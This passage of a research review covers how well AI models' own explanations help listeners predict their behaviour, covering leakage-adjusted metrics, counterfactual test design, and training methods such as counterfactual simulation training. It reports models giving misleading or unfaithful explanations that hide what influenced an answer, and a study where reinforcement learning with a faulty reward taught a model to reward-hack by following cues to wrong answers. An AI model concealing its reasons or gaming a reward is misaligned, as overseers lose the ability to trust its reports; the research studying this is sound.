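Their method has the listener predict each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The listener is a language model, and in training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation so that it would learn to work with whatever it got. If the listener is right from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. They then compute the uplift separately for the non-leaking group (k = 0) and the leaking group (k = 1):

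LAS_k = (1/n_k) × Σ ( 1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x] ), summed over the examples in group k

LAS = (LAS_0 + LAS_1) / 2

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. In this formula, ŷ is the target's answer, ê is its explanation and n_k is the number of examples in the group. The term 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the listener predicts the answer from the question and explanation, and 1[ŷ | x] is 1 if it does so from the question alone, so each example contributes −1, 0 or 1.

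The adjustment can make a large difference. With the human explanations for the sentence pairs, the listener was right 98.36% of the time, but the LAS was only 4.31 points. Most of the pairs were easy to predict without an explanation, and most of the explanations leaked.

Averaging the two groups equally prevents an explainer from raising its score just by leaking more often. But within the leaking group, the listener still does better partly because the explanation gives away the answer. Equal weighting can also make a very small group count for half the score. On the sentence pairs, the roughly 3% of human explanations that didn't leak had as much influence as the other 97%.

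Asking about new inputs removes the simplest leaks, particularly if the listener knows the original answer from the start. But an explanation can still happen to contain the answer to the new question. In one case from Hong and Roth, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, and the target's chain of thought included this observation. The listener predicted a date when it didn't see the chain of thought, but correctly predicted that the target would give no answer when it did. The test counts this as a success for the explanation, even though the listener mostly learned from it what the target had concluded about this one office.

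An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a listener answers 100 counterfactual questions about a target, and gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 right with them. The raw gain is 79 − 70 = 9 points, and the normalised gain is 9/30 = 0.30. Now suppose that for 20 of the questions the explanation practically states what the target will answer:

| Questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
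|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given away (20) | 14 | 20 | 30 points | 1.00 |
| Answer not given away (80) | 56 | 59 | 3.75 points | 0.125 |
| All (100) | 70 | 79 | 9 points | 0.30 |

On the 80 questions where the listener had to work out the answer, the explanations removed only an eighth of the errors. Leakage on the other fifth of the questions more than doubled both scores. Averaging the two groups equally, as LAS does, would give (30 + 3.75)/2 = 16.9 points, which is higher than the unadjusted gain. Hase and colleagues designed LAS for data where most explanations leak, so that the average gives extra weight to those that don't. When few explanations leak, as here, the average gives extra weight to the leaking ones, and it would be better to report the gain on the 80 questions by itself.

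### When the output is a long text

Everything so far assumes that a prediction is either right or wrong. For short free-text answers, Hong and Roth score exact matches and the word overlap between the predicted answer and the real one. Neither measure works for a summary of a news article, because nobody can predict its wording.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the definition of the mental model to deal with this, making h(x') a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, someone who then reads an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics can expect the summary to mention the ceremony. The explanation is useful because it narrows down the possible summaries, even though a great many remain. A prediction is right if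 the target's real output is in the set.

People can't list every summary in such a set, so the researchers break each explanation into atomic units, meaning separate pieces of information such as "the key event" or "quotes". They count a new article as predictable only if it contains something matching every unit. Precision is then a proportion:

precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the target's new output) / (all units of the explanation)

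If an explanation names four things and the new summary includes three of them, precision is 0.75.

This worked better for news than for medical advice, the other task tested. An explanation of medical advice links the patient's symptoms to recommendations, so GPT-4 Turbo had to sort the units into details about the patient, which should appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear in the new answer. Annotators judged that it had broken down 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a possible cause, as a symptom the patient had reported. Almost all the counterfactual news articles contained every unit they needed, but only 52 of the 90 counterfactual medical questions did. A low medical score may therefore partly reflect flaws in the test.

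To check that the score measured what they intended, Limpijankit and colleagues let the target see its earlier explanation while it wrote the new output. The target could then follow the explanation, and precision rose to 1.00. This is also a reason to have the target answer each new input without seeing what it wrote before, since otherwise the test measures whether it can follow instructions.

Their test has no Phase 1, which is a serious gap for summaries. Nearly any competent summary of a news story mentions the key event, so an explanation can score well by describing what all summaries have in common. For long outputs, Chen and colleagues had suggested mixing the target's real output with fake ones and asking the listener to pick it out. The fakes would have to suit the explanation being tested. For example, if the explanation is that named people and places are important, the fakes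 should leave them out. A listener could do this task with and without the explanation, which would supply the missing baseline.

### Where the new inputs come from

The choice of counterfactual inputs largely determines which mistakes in an explanation a test can catch. One source of these inputs is the cue experiments described earlier, where the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. Researchers can use these experiments to prove that an explanation left out a real cause, but not to measure how well it covers the other causes. Mayne and colleagues also object that these tests only work on models that fall for the cue, which they say is becoming less common. If a model ignores the cue, the cue has no effect on the answer for the explanation to disclose.

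Researchers can also have a language model write the questions. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an explanation and asked for new questions that a reader could probably answer from it. They generated ten questions per explanation for StrategyQA, a public set of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". Annotators could predict an answer to only 59% of these questions. The questions were more varied than those from an older tool that edited the original question without using the explanation.

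Questions written this way are good for detecting when a model contradicts itself, as GPT-4 did about pork in Casablanca, but much worse for finding what an explanation omits. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but gives their income as the reason. A question writer who reads that explanation will ask about applicants with other incomes and may never change the postcode.

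Such questions can also test general knowledge rather than the explanation. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the listener needs to know what weight the target would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

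Researchers have more control over what changes in a question when they use specific kinds of edit. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made four kinds of edit to StrategyQA questions and compared the edited questions with ones written by models. They swapped a key term for a related one, changed the strength of a word such as "all" or "some", added a relevant fact, or altered an assumption behind the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

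With an edit like this, researchers know exactly which change the listener has to think about. But small edits often leave the target's answer unchanged. Before reading any explanation, people correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of answers for three of the four kinds of edit, often by assuming that the model would give the same answer again, so explanations had little room to improve their predictions. When the edit altered an assumption, only 36% of their predictions were right, which left far more room.

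Automatic edits can also produce nonsense. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records and got patients whose details were medically inconsistent. They also object that editing one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. For example, a model might treat age as important only in patients with a certain kind of chest pain.

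Their alternative is to use similar cases that already exist. They took seven public datasets, most of them tables of records, and turned each record into a short description. They paired each original case with others that differed in at most two features, making sure to include some with different true outcomes, which gave 7,000 pairs. The inputs are realistic, and nobody wrote them to suit the explanation, so a factor the explanation leaves out has a fair chance of changing.

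This works best when the data is in a table and the answer has two options. If two features change at once, you can't tell from a wrong prediction which of them the explanation got wrong. The method also can't cover situations that aren't in the data, such as dangerous or very unusual ones. For free text, Hong and Roth used a looser version and paired each of 1,204 questions with another question about the same passage. These follow-ups are natural but were picked at random, so an accurate explanation of the first answer could have no bearing on the second.

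### People and models as listeners

People are slow and expensive listeners. Chen and colleagues made annotators pass an 11-question exam before they could start, and then had three of them judge every counterfactual question. Mayne and colleagues used only models, some of which made more than 120,000 predictions each. Whether a model can stand in for a person depends on how closely its judgements match human ones, and several of these studies measured that:

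| Study | What the listeners judged | Measure | Person and person | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to StrategyQA questions | Cohen's kappa | 0.504 | 0.486 (GPT-4) |
| Chen and colleagues | Which of two replies a model prefers | Cohen's kappa | 0.265 | 0.296 (GPT-4) |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Units present in news texts | Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.61 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
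| Limpijankit and colleagues | Units present in medical texts | Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.65 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Hase and colleagues | Whether an explanation leaks | Rank correlation | not reported | 0.53 (T5) |
| Hase and colleagues | Whether an explanation helps, per example | Rank correlation | not reported | 0.29 (T5) |
| Hong and Roth | Answers to edited and model-written questions | Share of matching predictions | not reported | about 0.60 |

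Cohen's kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, while the older GPT-3 did much worse, at 0.339 and 0.058 on the two tasks from Chen and colleagues. But human agreement is an easy standard to meet when people hardly agree with each other. Their kappa on the preference task was only 0.265, so it's unclear what a model would have to do to count as a good substitute for human judges.

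The tasks with high agreement also require less of the listener. Limpijankit's judges checked whether a piece of information appeared in a text they could see, and Chen's decided whether an explanation entailed an answer. When Hong and Roth had listeners predict the target's answer directly, the model and the people agreed on about 60% of yes/no predictions, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

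For the leakage paper, three of its authors played the listener on 600 examples. They agreed fairly well with the T5 model about which explanations leaked, but much less about which ones helped. This is the weakest result in the table, but it may be the most important because it concerns uplift. Often an explanation confused the model but not the humans, or the humans could already guess the answer without it. The paper also found that people and models were each better at predicting their own kind, with an average difference in accuracy of almost 13 points. Using a model as the listener may therefore overestimate how much a model's explanation will help a human reader.

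Differences in scoring can widen the gap further. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the model listeners could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while the 28 human volunteers had to choose yes or no every time. When GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's chains of thought for questions with an altered assumption, its accuracy rose from 34% to 65%, mainly because it answered more of the questions. The share it answered rose from 41% to 76%, while its accuracy on those went from 83% to 84%. The human volunteers gained two points across all question types combined.

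## What the tests show about explanations models give without special training

Most explanations of AI models did little to help people predict the models' behavior, even before language models wrote the explanations. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 of a network's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's output for edited inputs, with and without explanations of the originals.

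Only two of twenty comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. LIME, a method that lists the features that mattered most to a prediction and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points, from an average of 71%. On film reviews it added one point. The other significant gain, 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, came from a method that explains a prediction by showing a similar known case. Twenty comparisons at the usual threshold will produce about one significant result by chance, so even these two gains are weaker evidence than they appear. But the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points either way, so smaller gains could easily have gone undetected.

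The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not seem to predict how much an explanation would help in the counterfactual test. They gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of methods that didn't clearly help them.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues found the same gap between approval and usefulness in explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered StrategyQA's yes/no questions and judged which of two replies people would prefer. Precision was about 80%, on tasks where guessing gets 50%, and chains of thought did not do substantially better than post hoc explanations. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility, so training a model for human approval could produce explanations that people like more but that don't help them predict the model any better.

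Chen and colleagues call 80% low, but they did not measure how well listeners would have predicted without the explanations. Mills and colleagues made that comparison in the ALMANACS benchmark and found that explanations gave no benefit on average. The models being predicted were two open models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The questions covered twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score measures how far GPT-4's predicted probability of a "yes" was from the model's actual probability, with 0 for a perfect match.

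Without explanations, GPT-4's average error in predicting the target models was 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger. With the targets' own written reasons, it was 0.10 for both. None of the three other explanation methods reliably beat the no-explanation control either. On questions that tested the larger model's awareness of its own situation, the written reasons raised GPT-4's error from 0.12 to 0.27.

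Mills and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could use a true explanation by replacing the target with a simple formula. A rough description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. They also had ten people spend 40 hours each predicting a sample of the answers. Explanations made no clear difference to these people's predictions overall, although written reasons helped with the hiring questions.

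### A better result with newer models

Mayne and colleagues got a much more positive result in 2026. They tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's explanations improved the listeners' predictions on average.

Explanations raised the listeners' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the target. The normalised gain, which is the share of the listeners' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion that explanations help held when the researchers changed the listeners or the prompts, and when they replaced the explanations written for users with the targets' reasoning traces.

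Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6% and Gemma 3 27B's scored 34.9%, less than half the highest score possible given the randomness in the models' answers.

The gains also varied widely around the average. Across all targets, the normalised gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes, but only 6.0% for Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group of people or another. For some pairs of model and dataset, the explanations had no detectable effect or made the predictions worse.

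### Does a model know more about itself?

Mayne and colleagues also tried the stricter control described earlier, replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family, and only listeners from families other than those of the target and the explainer. These are the normalised gains:

| Target's family | Target's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
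|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, the target's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. The differences are too consistent to be noise. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves.

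The researchers consider a less interesting cause of the advantage, which is that a reasoning model can look back at its reasoning trace when it explains its answer. The Gemma 3 models don't write such traces but still showed an advantage, the smallest of the five.

The advantage of a model's own explanation seems real but small. Another model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the listener was common to capable models. For example, if they all treat high blood sugar as a sign of diabetes, the listener can learn this from any of their explanations.

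The other model was also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it was explaining its own answer and had not seen how the target answered other cases. The experiment can't rule out that an explainer that had studied the target's answers would have matched or beaten the target's own explanation.

### Yes/no questions, for models and for people

In January 2026, Hong and Roth reported gains that look far larger. Their targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, which answered StrategyQA questions and altered versions of them. Chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 30 points when GPT-3.5 was the listener, and post hoc explanations raised it by 32. For GPT-4.1, a stronger listener, the gains were 15 and 16 points, respectively.

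Much of this comes from counting refusals to guess as wrong predictions. In the earlier case where GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 34% to 65%, replacing each refusal with a coin flip would have raised it from about 64% to 76%, a gain of 13 points instead of 31. GPT-4's explanations changed GPT-3.5's accuracy on the questions it attempted by between −3 and +7 points, depending on the type of question and explanation.

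Hong and Roth's study helps address the earlier doubt about the results from Mayne and colleagues, that explanations may only have made listeners expect the first answer again. After reading GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1, acting as the listener, repeated GPT-4's original answer less often on all seven types of question. The drop reached almost 30 points when the original answer was wrong. Some of the drop may come from GPT-4.1 attempting harder questions that it had refused before, but it is difficult to explain if explanations only make the first answer more convincing.

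The human volunteers' accuracy was two percentage points higher with explanations, or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations raised their confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made each guess. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also decided the answer to the new question. For example, one volunteer read that American schools offer free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and correctly predicted how the model would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped least when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed.

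### What should the explanation contain?

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared explanations that models wrote themselves with explanations built from measurements of what influenced the model. The targets were the three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A method called MExGen altered parts of the passage to see which had most effect on the answer. The researchers then put its findings into words, either by inserting the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template or by having GPT-4o-mini write a more fluent version. GPT-5-mini was the listener. The table shows how many points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers it predicted exactly:

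| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's post hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent version by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the content of an explanation matters more than its fluency, since the fluent version used the same evidence as the templates and hardly helped. But the prompts gave the listener both questions and the target's first answer, not the passage, so explanations that quoted the passage may have helped simply by supplying facts the listener would otherwise have had to guess.

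One example shows how rewording could remove such facts. The question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The quoted sentence named Arthur Woolf and added that in 1804 he had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling. GPT-4o-mini's rewording kept the patent but left out the invention. If the next question had been about the invention, only the quotation would have helped.

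MExGen's measurements still helped find a useful sentence to quote. For Llama, quoting the sentence MExGen rated most influential added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage. But the size of the benefit depends on the model making the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the most influential sentence added only 3.9 points, while Llama's chain of thought still added 17.9.

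The large gap between chains of thought and post hoc explanations may also be particular to this task. Hong and Roth found no advantage for chains of thought in their January study, and neither did Chen and colleagues. In both studies, the listener had no hidden passage to learn about. Length doesn't explain most of the gap, at least for Llama, whose chains of thought averaged 31 words and post hoc explanations 26.

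### Summaries and medical advice

In tests on longer outputs, models' explanations have scored higher for summaries than for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues asked people to check whether GPT-4 Turbo's outputs contained what its earlier explanations implied. For news summaries, precision was 81% with chains of thought and 89% with post hoc explanations. For replies to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, it was 51% and 59%, respectively. In a larger automatic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, precision ranged from 66% to 93% for summaries and from 46% to 66% for medical advice.

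The explanations of summaries also applied to a wider variety of inputs, with a generality of about 0.5 compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for the medical ones. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at describing a skill, such as summarising, than how they use knowledge. Medical advice can change completely when a patient adds one detail. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop taking it. An accurate explanation of the first reply would not help a reader predict the second.

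The instructions probably widened the difference between the news and medical scores. The news prompt instructed the models to describe only abstract elements of the summary and included a threat of a heavy penalty for being specific. A summary can easily match an explanation that mentions only "the major outcomes". For medical questions, the models had to name specific symptoms, causes and recommendations. The lack of a baseline makes the high score for news even harder to interpret.

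### Explanations that mislead

An average gain doesn't show how many predictions got worse. In Hong and Roth's June study, reading Llama-3-8B's chains of thought changed 332 of GPT-5-mini's 1,204 predictions from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. Post hoc explanations corrected 90 predictions and made 51 wrong, while the most influential word on its own corrected 58 and made 62 wrong.

Mayne and colleagues counted what they call highly misleading explanations, those for which all five listeners made the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For the larger models it was mostly between 6% and 9%, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The definition doesn't require the listeners to have been right without the explanation, so some of these may be hard cases. It also leaves out explanations that misled only some listeners.

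One of GPT-5.2's failures came from Moral Machines. If a car continued, it would kill four men, and if it swerved, it would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader of the explanation would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

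This looks like a model leaving out an embarrassing bias. Mayne and colleagues tested whether that was the usual pattern by checking which feature changes made a misleading explanation more likely. In the income predictions, changing education or occupation raised the risk, while changing race, sex or age did not. They think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter to the task, and are not mainly trying to hide social bias.

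That is plausible for these datasets, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If race hardly affects a model's income predictions, changing it in the input will rarely show that an explanation is wrong, so the result can't tell us how often the model's explanations would mention race if it did affect the predictions.

People can also rely too much on an explanation. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail that is irrelevant to the model's next answer can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

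### Why the verdicts differ

The studies gave their listeners different amounts of information to start with. In ALMANACS, the listener always saw how the target had answered ten similar questions, while in the tests by Mayne and colleagues it saw one answer. If a target's answers depend heavily on age, for example, a listener may already have noticed this after seeing ten of them, but would need the explanation to learn it after seeing only one.

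Explanations also add less when the listener can predict more without them. On StrategyQA questions with extra facts added, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 62.7% of answers without an explanation and GPT-3.5 only 40.5%, so GPT-4.1 had less to gain. The right baseline depends on the listener. Someone using a model for the first time knows roughly as much about it as Mayne's listeners did. A developer with thousands of logged answers knows more than the listener in ALMANACS did, and would need a much better explanation to learn anything from it.

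The form of the input also matters. A patient record has a limited number of features, and an explanation can name the few that decided the answer. This made records easier to explain long before models explained themselves. LIME's 11-point gain on census records in 2020 is equivalent to a normalised gain of about 38%, similar to that of the best models in 2026, although the margin of error is very large. Mayne's seven datasets include a version of the same census data. The ALMANACS questions, by contrast, are short stories about subjects such as moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas in Moral Machines, explanations from Mayne's models improved listeners' predictions very little.

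The results also depend on the choice of counterfactual inputs. Human volunteers gained between 2 and 6 points on questions that Hong and Roth edited in controlled ways, but between −2 and +1 on questions that models wrote. No type of edit was best for every listener. GPT-3.5 usually gained most when the edit swapped one term for a related one, while GPT-4.1 did well with changes to words like "all" and "some".

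Mills and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. For each topic, they kept the 15 question templates where generalising from known answers to new ones was most difficult, and they used phrases in the test questions that had not appeared in the examples. Mayne and colleagues chose cases that differed from the original in at most two features, so most of what the explanation mentioned still applied. An explanation that failed the test by Mills and colleagues could therefore easily pass the one by Mayne and colleagues.

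Better models might account for the rest. The models tested in ALMANACS date from 2023, and when Mills and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, they kept their conclusion without testing newer families. Mayne and colleagues' results on successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, suggest that explanations may become more faithful during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Among the six Qwen 3 models, the gain rose with each increase in size.

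But size can't be the whole reason. Mayne's targets included models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, smaller than either target in ALMANACS, and even their explanations helped. The commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and making models reason for longer brought little improvement. Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, the same test. Claude's precision was 6 to 9 points higher for news summaries but only 1 or 2 points higher for medical advice, and precision alone doesn't show how much the explanations helped. None of the studies that measured uplift compared models from both years, so they don't show whether the difference in their results came from better explanations or easier questions. Running the written-reasons part of ALMANACS on the open models from Mayne's study could answer this with little effort, since it needs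 no human raters.

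## Counterfactual Simulation Training

Nobody had trained the models in those tests to pass them. But a score that a computer can calculate can also guide training, and Hase and colleagues tried this in their 2020 paper on leakage. They trained a target and a listener together, both of them T5 models. The target learned to answer questions and imitate human explanations, and in one version it also received a reward for each explanation:

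reward = α × P(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) × P(ŷ | ê)

P is the probability that the listener assigns to the target's answer ŷ. The first term grows when the listener can predict the answer from the question x and the explanation ê together. The second penalizes explanations that let the listener predict the answer without the question, so the target gains little by repeating its answer in the explanation, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training with this version was unstable. A second version expressed the same idea as an ordinary loss and reduced leakage in one setting from about 86% to 75%, but only one of its four changes in leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant. That score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so on balance the explanations still made the listener's predictions worse.

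In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B on examples of answers that fit an explanation. To make the examples, GPT-4 read a question and its explanation, such as "all birds can fly", and wrote related questions, which Claude 2 answered in keeping with the explanation. Average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. In one case, the model gave nearly the same explanation before and after training, that *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier* because the films came out in 2015 and 2014. The explanation's precision still rose from 6% to 95%, because the model now answered the related questions differently. Claude 2 followed the explanation regardless of what Llama would have answered, so this training can change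 a model's behaviour to fit its explanations as easily as it can change the explanations to fit the behaviour.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built training data from questions where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but its chain of thought didn't mention the cue's influence. Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it said the cue had decided the answer. After training on two cues, Llama mentioned the influence of other cues 43% of the time, up from 8%.

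The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that favored following cues to wrong answers. Llama learned to follow the cues almost every time, and the rate at which it admitted this rose to 94%. Only 6% of its responses followed a cue without saying so, compared with 88% when the researchers skipped the first stage. When the first stage had instead trained Llama to ignore cues, 99% did, because it learned from the reward to follow them again. But by the end nearly every answer followed the cue, so a model that always admitted influence would have scored at least as well.

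### From a score to training examples

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a listener to decide which chains of thought a model should imitate. The method, CST for short, has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of inputs. In the simplest pairs, the original input contains a cue, and the counterfactual input is the same question without it.
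2. The target answers both, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. The listener reads the original question, its chain of thought and its answer, then predicts the target's answer to the counterfactual input. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful.
4. An untrained copy of the target rewrites each chain that failed, until the listener predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
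5. The target trains on the chains that passed as examples to imitate, and on those that failed as examples to avoid.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. None of these steps penalizes the target for following a cue, so a trained model may defer to Stanford professors as much as before, provided its chain of thought makes this clear.

The researchers used six cues for training and kept six others for testing. The training cues include a tick next to an option, a forged answer key and a professor's endorsement. The held-out cues include a user whose boss has threatened to fire them, a user who remembers the answer from school, and a ouija board. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The training cues changed its answers 35% of the time, and the held-out cues 16%. Every question has two options, so a changed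 answer moves either towards the cue or away from it.

The second kind of pair is more general. A language model writes a related question, for example by turning "most" into "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances. Hase and Potts keep only questions to which the target and the listener give different answers. Otherwise the listener could predict the target's answer just by answering the question on its own.

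The rewriter has a large advantage over the target. It is given both questions, both chains of thought and both answers, which show whether the cue made a difference. It also follows a script: if the cue changed the answer, the new chain must first argue for the answer the target gave without the cue, then say that the answer is changing because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the chain must argue for the answer and state that the cue didn't influence it. Nearly all of these rewrites pass.

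For general counterfactuals, the rewriter has no script, only instructions to make the target's behaviour easier to predict and not to refer to the second question. At most 70% to 80% of these rewrites pass, so the target writes 16 chains for each original question instead of one, so that some may pass without rewriting.

### The loss

For each original input x, training lowers this quantity:

L = −R log p(e⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(e⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

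Here e⁺ is a chain of thought that passed and y⁺ is the answer that follows it, while e⁻ and y⁻ are a failed chain and its answer. p is the probability the target currently gives each of these texts.

The first term falls as the good text becomes more likely. With natural logarithms, −log p is 2.30 when p is 0.1 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The second term rises as the bad text becomes more likely, from 0.11 when p is 0.1 to 2.30 when p is 0.9, before the weights are applied. λ is 0.4, so avoiding bad examples counts for less than imitating good ones, though values from 0.1 to 1 gave similar results. The tiny number ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

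R is the weight of the example. The listener predicts both with and without the chain of thought, and R depends on whether it did better or worse with the chain. Hase and Potts set R to 5 in both cases, so a chain that let the listener correct a mistake counts for more than one that came with an easy prediction. Training on every chain that passed, without these weights or any bad examples, worked less well.

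A chain can help only if the listener would have been wrong without it, and with cues that usually means the cue changed the answer. Giving extra weight to examples where the chain helped therefore teaches the target to be influenced by cues as well as to admit it. At a weight of 5, cues changed large models' answers about as often after training as before, but higher weights could make cues change answers more often. To stop the target's other answers from drifting, Hase and Potts also trained it on some of its own responses to the counterfactual inputs, with a weight of 1.

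### Measuring admissions with G-mean

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of whether a listener can detect the influence of cues. Suppose cues change 40 of a model's 200 answers. A listener who always predicts "no change" detects none of these changes but is still right 160 times, or 80% of the time.

G-mean avoids this by combining two rates. Recall is the share of changed answers that the listener detects. Specificity is the share of unchanged answers that the listener correctly expects to stay the same, so it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. G-mean is their geometric mean:

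G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

If the listener, after reading the chains of thought, detects 30 of the 40 changes and is right about 144 of the 160 unchanged answers, recall is 30/40 = 0.75 and specificity is 144/160 = 0.90, so G-mean is √0.675, or about 82%. The listener who never predicts a change has a recall of 0, and one who always predicts a change has a specificity of 0, so both get a G-mean of 0. A model therefore can't score well by admitting influence whenever it sees a cue, as it could have on Turpin and colleagues' main measure.

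Most alarms can be false even when the G-mean is high. If cues changed only 100 answers in 10,000, the same recall and specificity would produce 75 true alarms and 990 false ones. Someone monitoring a model for a rare kind of influence would need a much lower false positive rate than the one in this example.

### Results on planted cues

The main experiments trained gpt-oss-120b, with Qwen3-235B as the listener, on four datasets: SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI), two sets of ethical questions, and law questions. On new questions containing the cues used in training, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. The listener given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought.

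Hase and Potts also trained several models on MMLU questions with cues, using a DeepSeek model as the listener:

| Target model | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Training cues | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | Held-out cues | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | Held-out cues | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | Dissuading cues, also used in training | 53% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Science questions (ARC) | 55% | 90% |
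| gpt-oss-20b | Everyday ethics questions | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 25% | 72% |

Training on MMLU carried over to cues and subjects it hadn't covered. Before training, the largest Qwen model's explanations were no more likely to disclose a cue's influence than the smallest model's, but they improved more with training. This advantage doesn't grow steadily with size, though. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the 235-billion-parameter one. Its explanations correctly reported a cue's influence more often, but they also falsely reported it more often.

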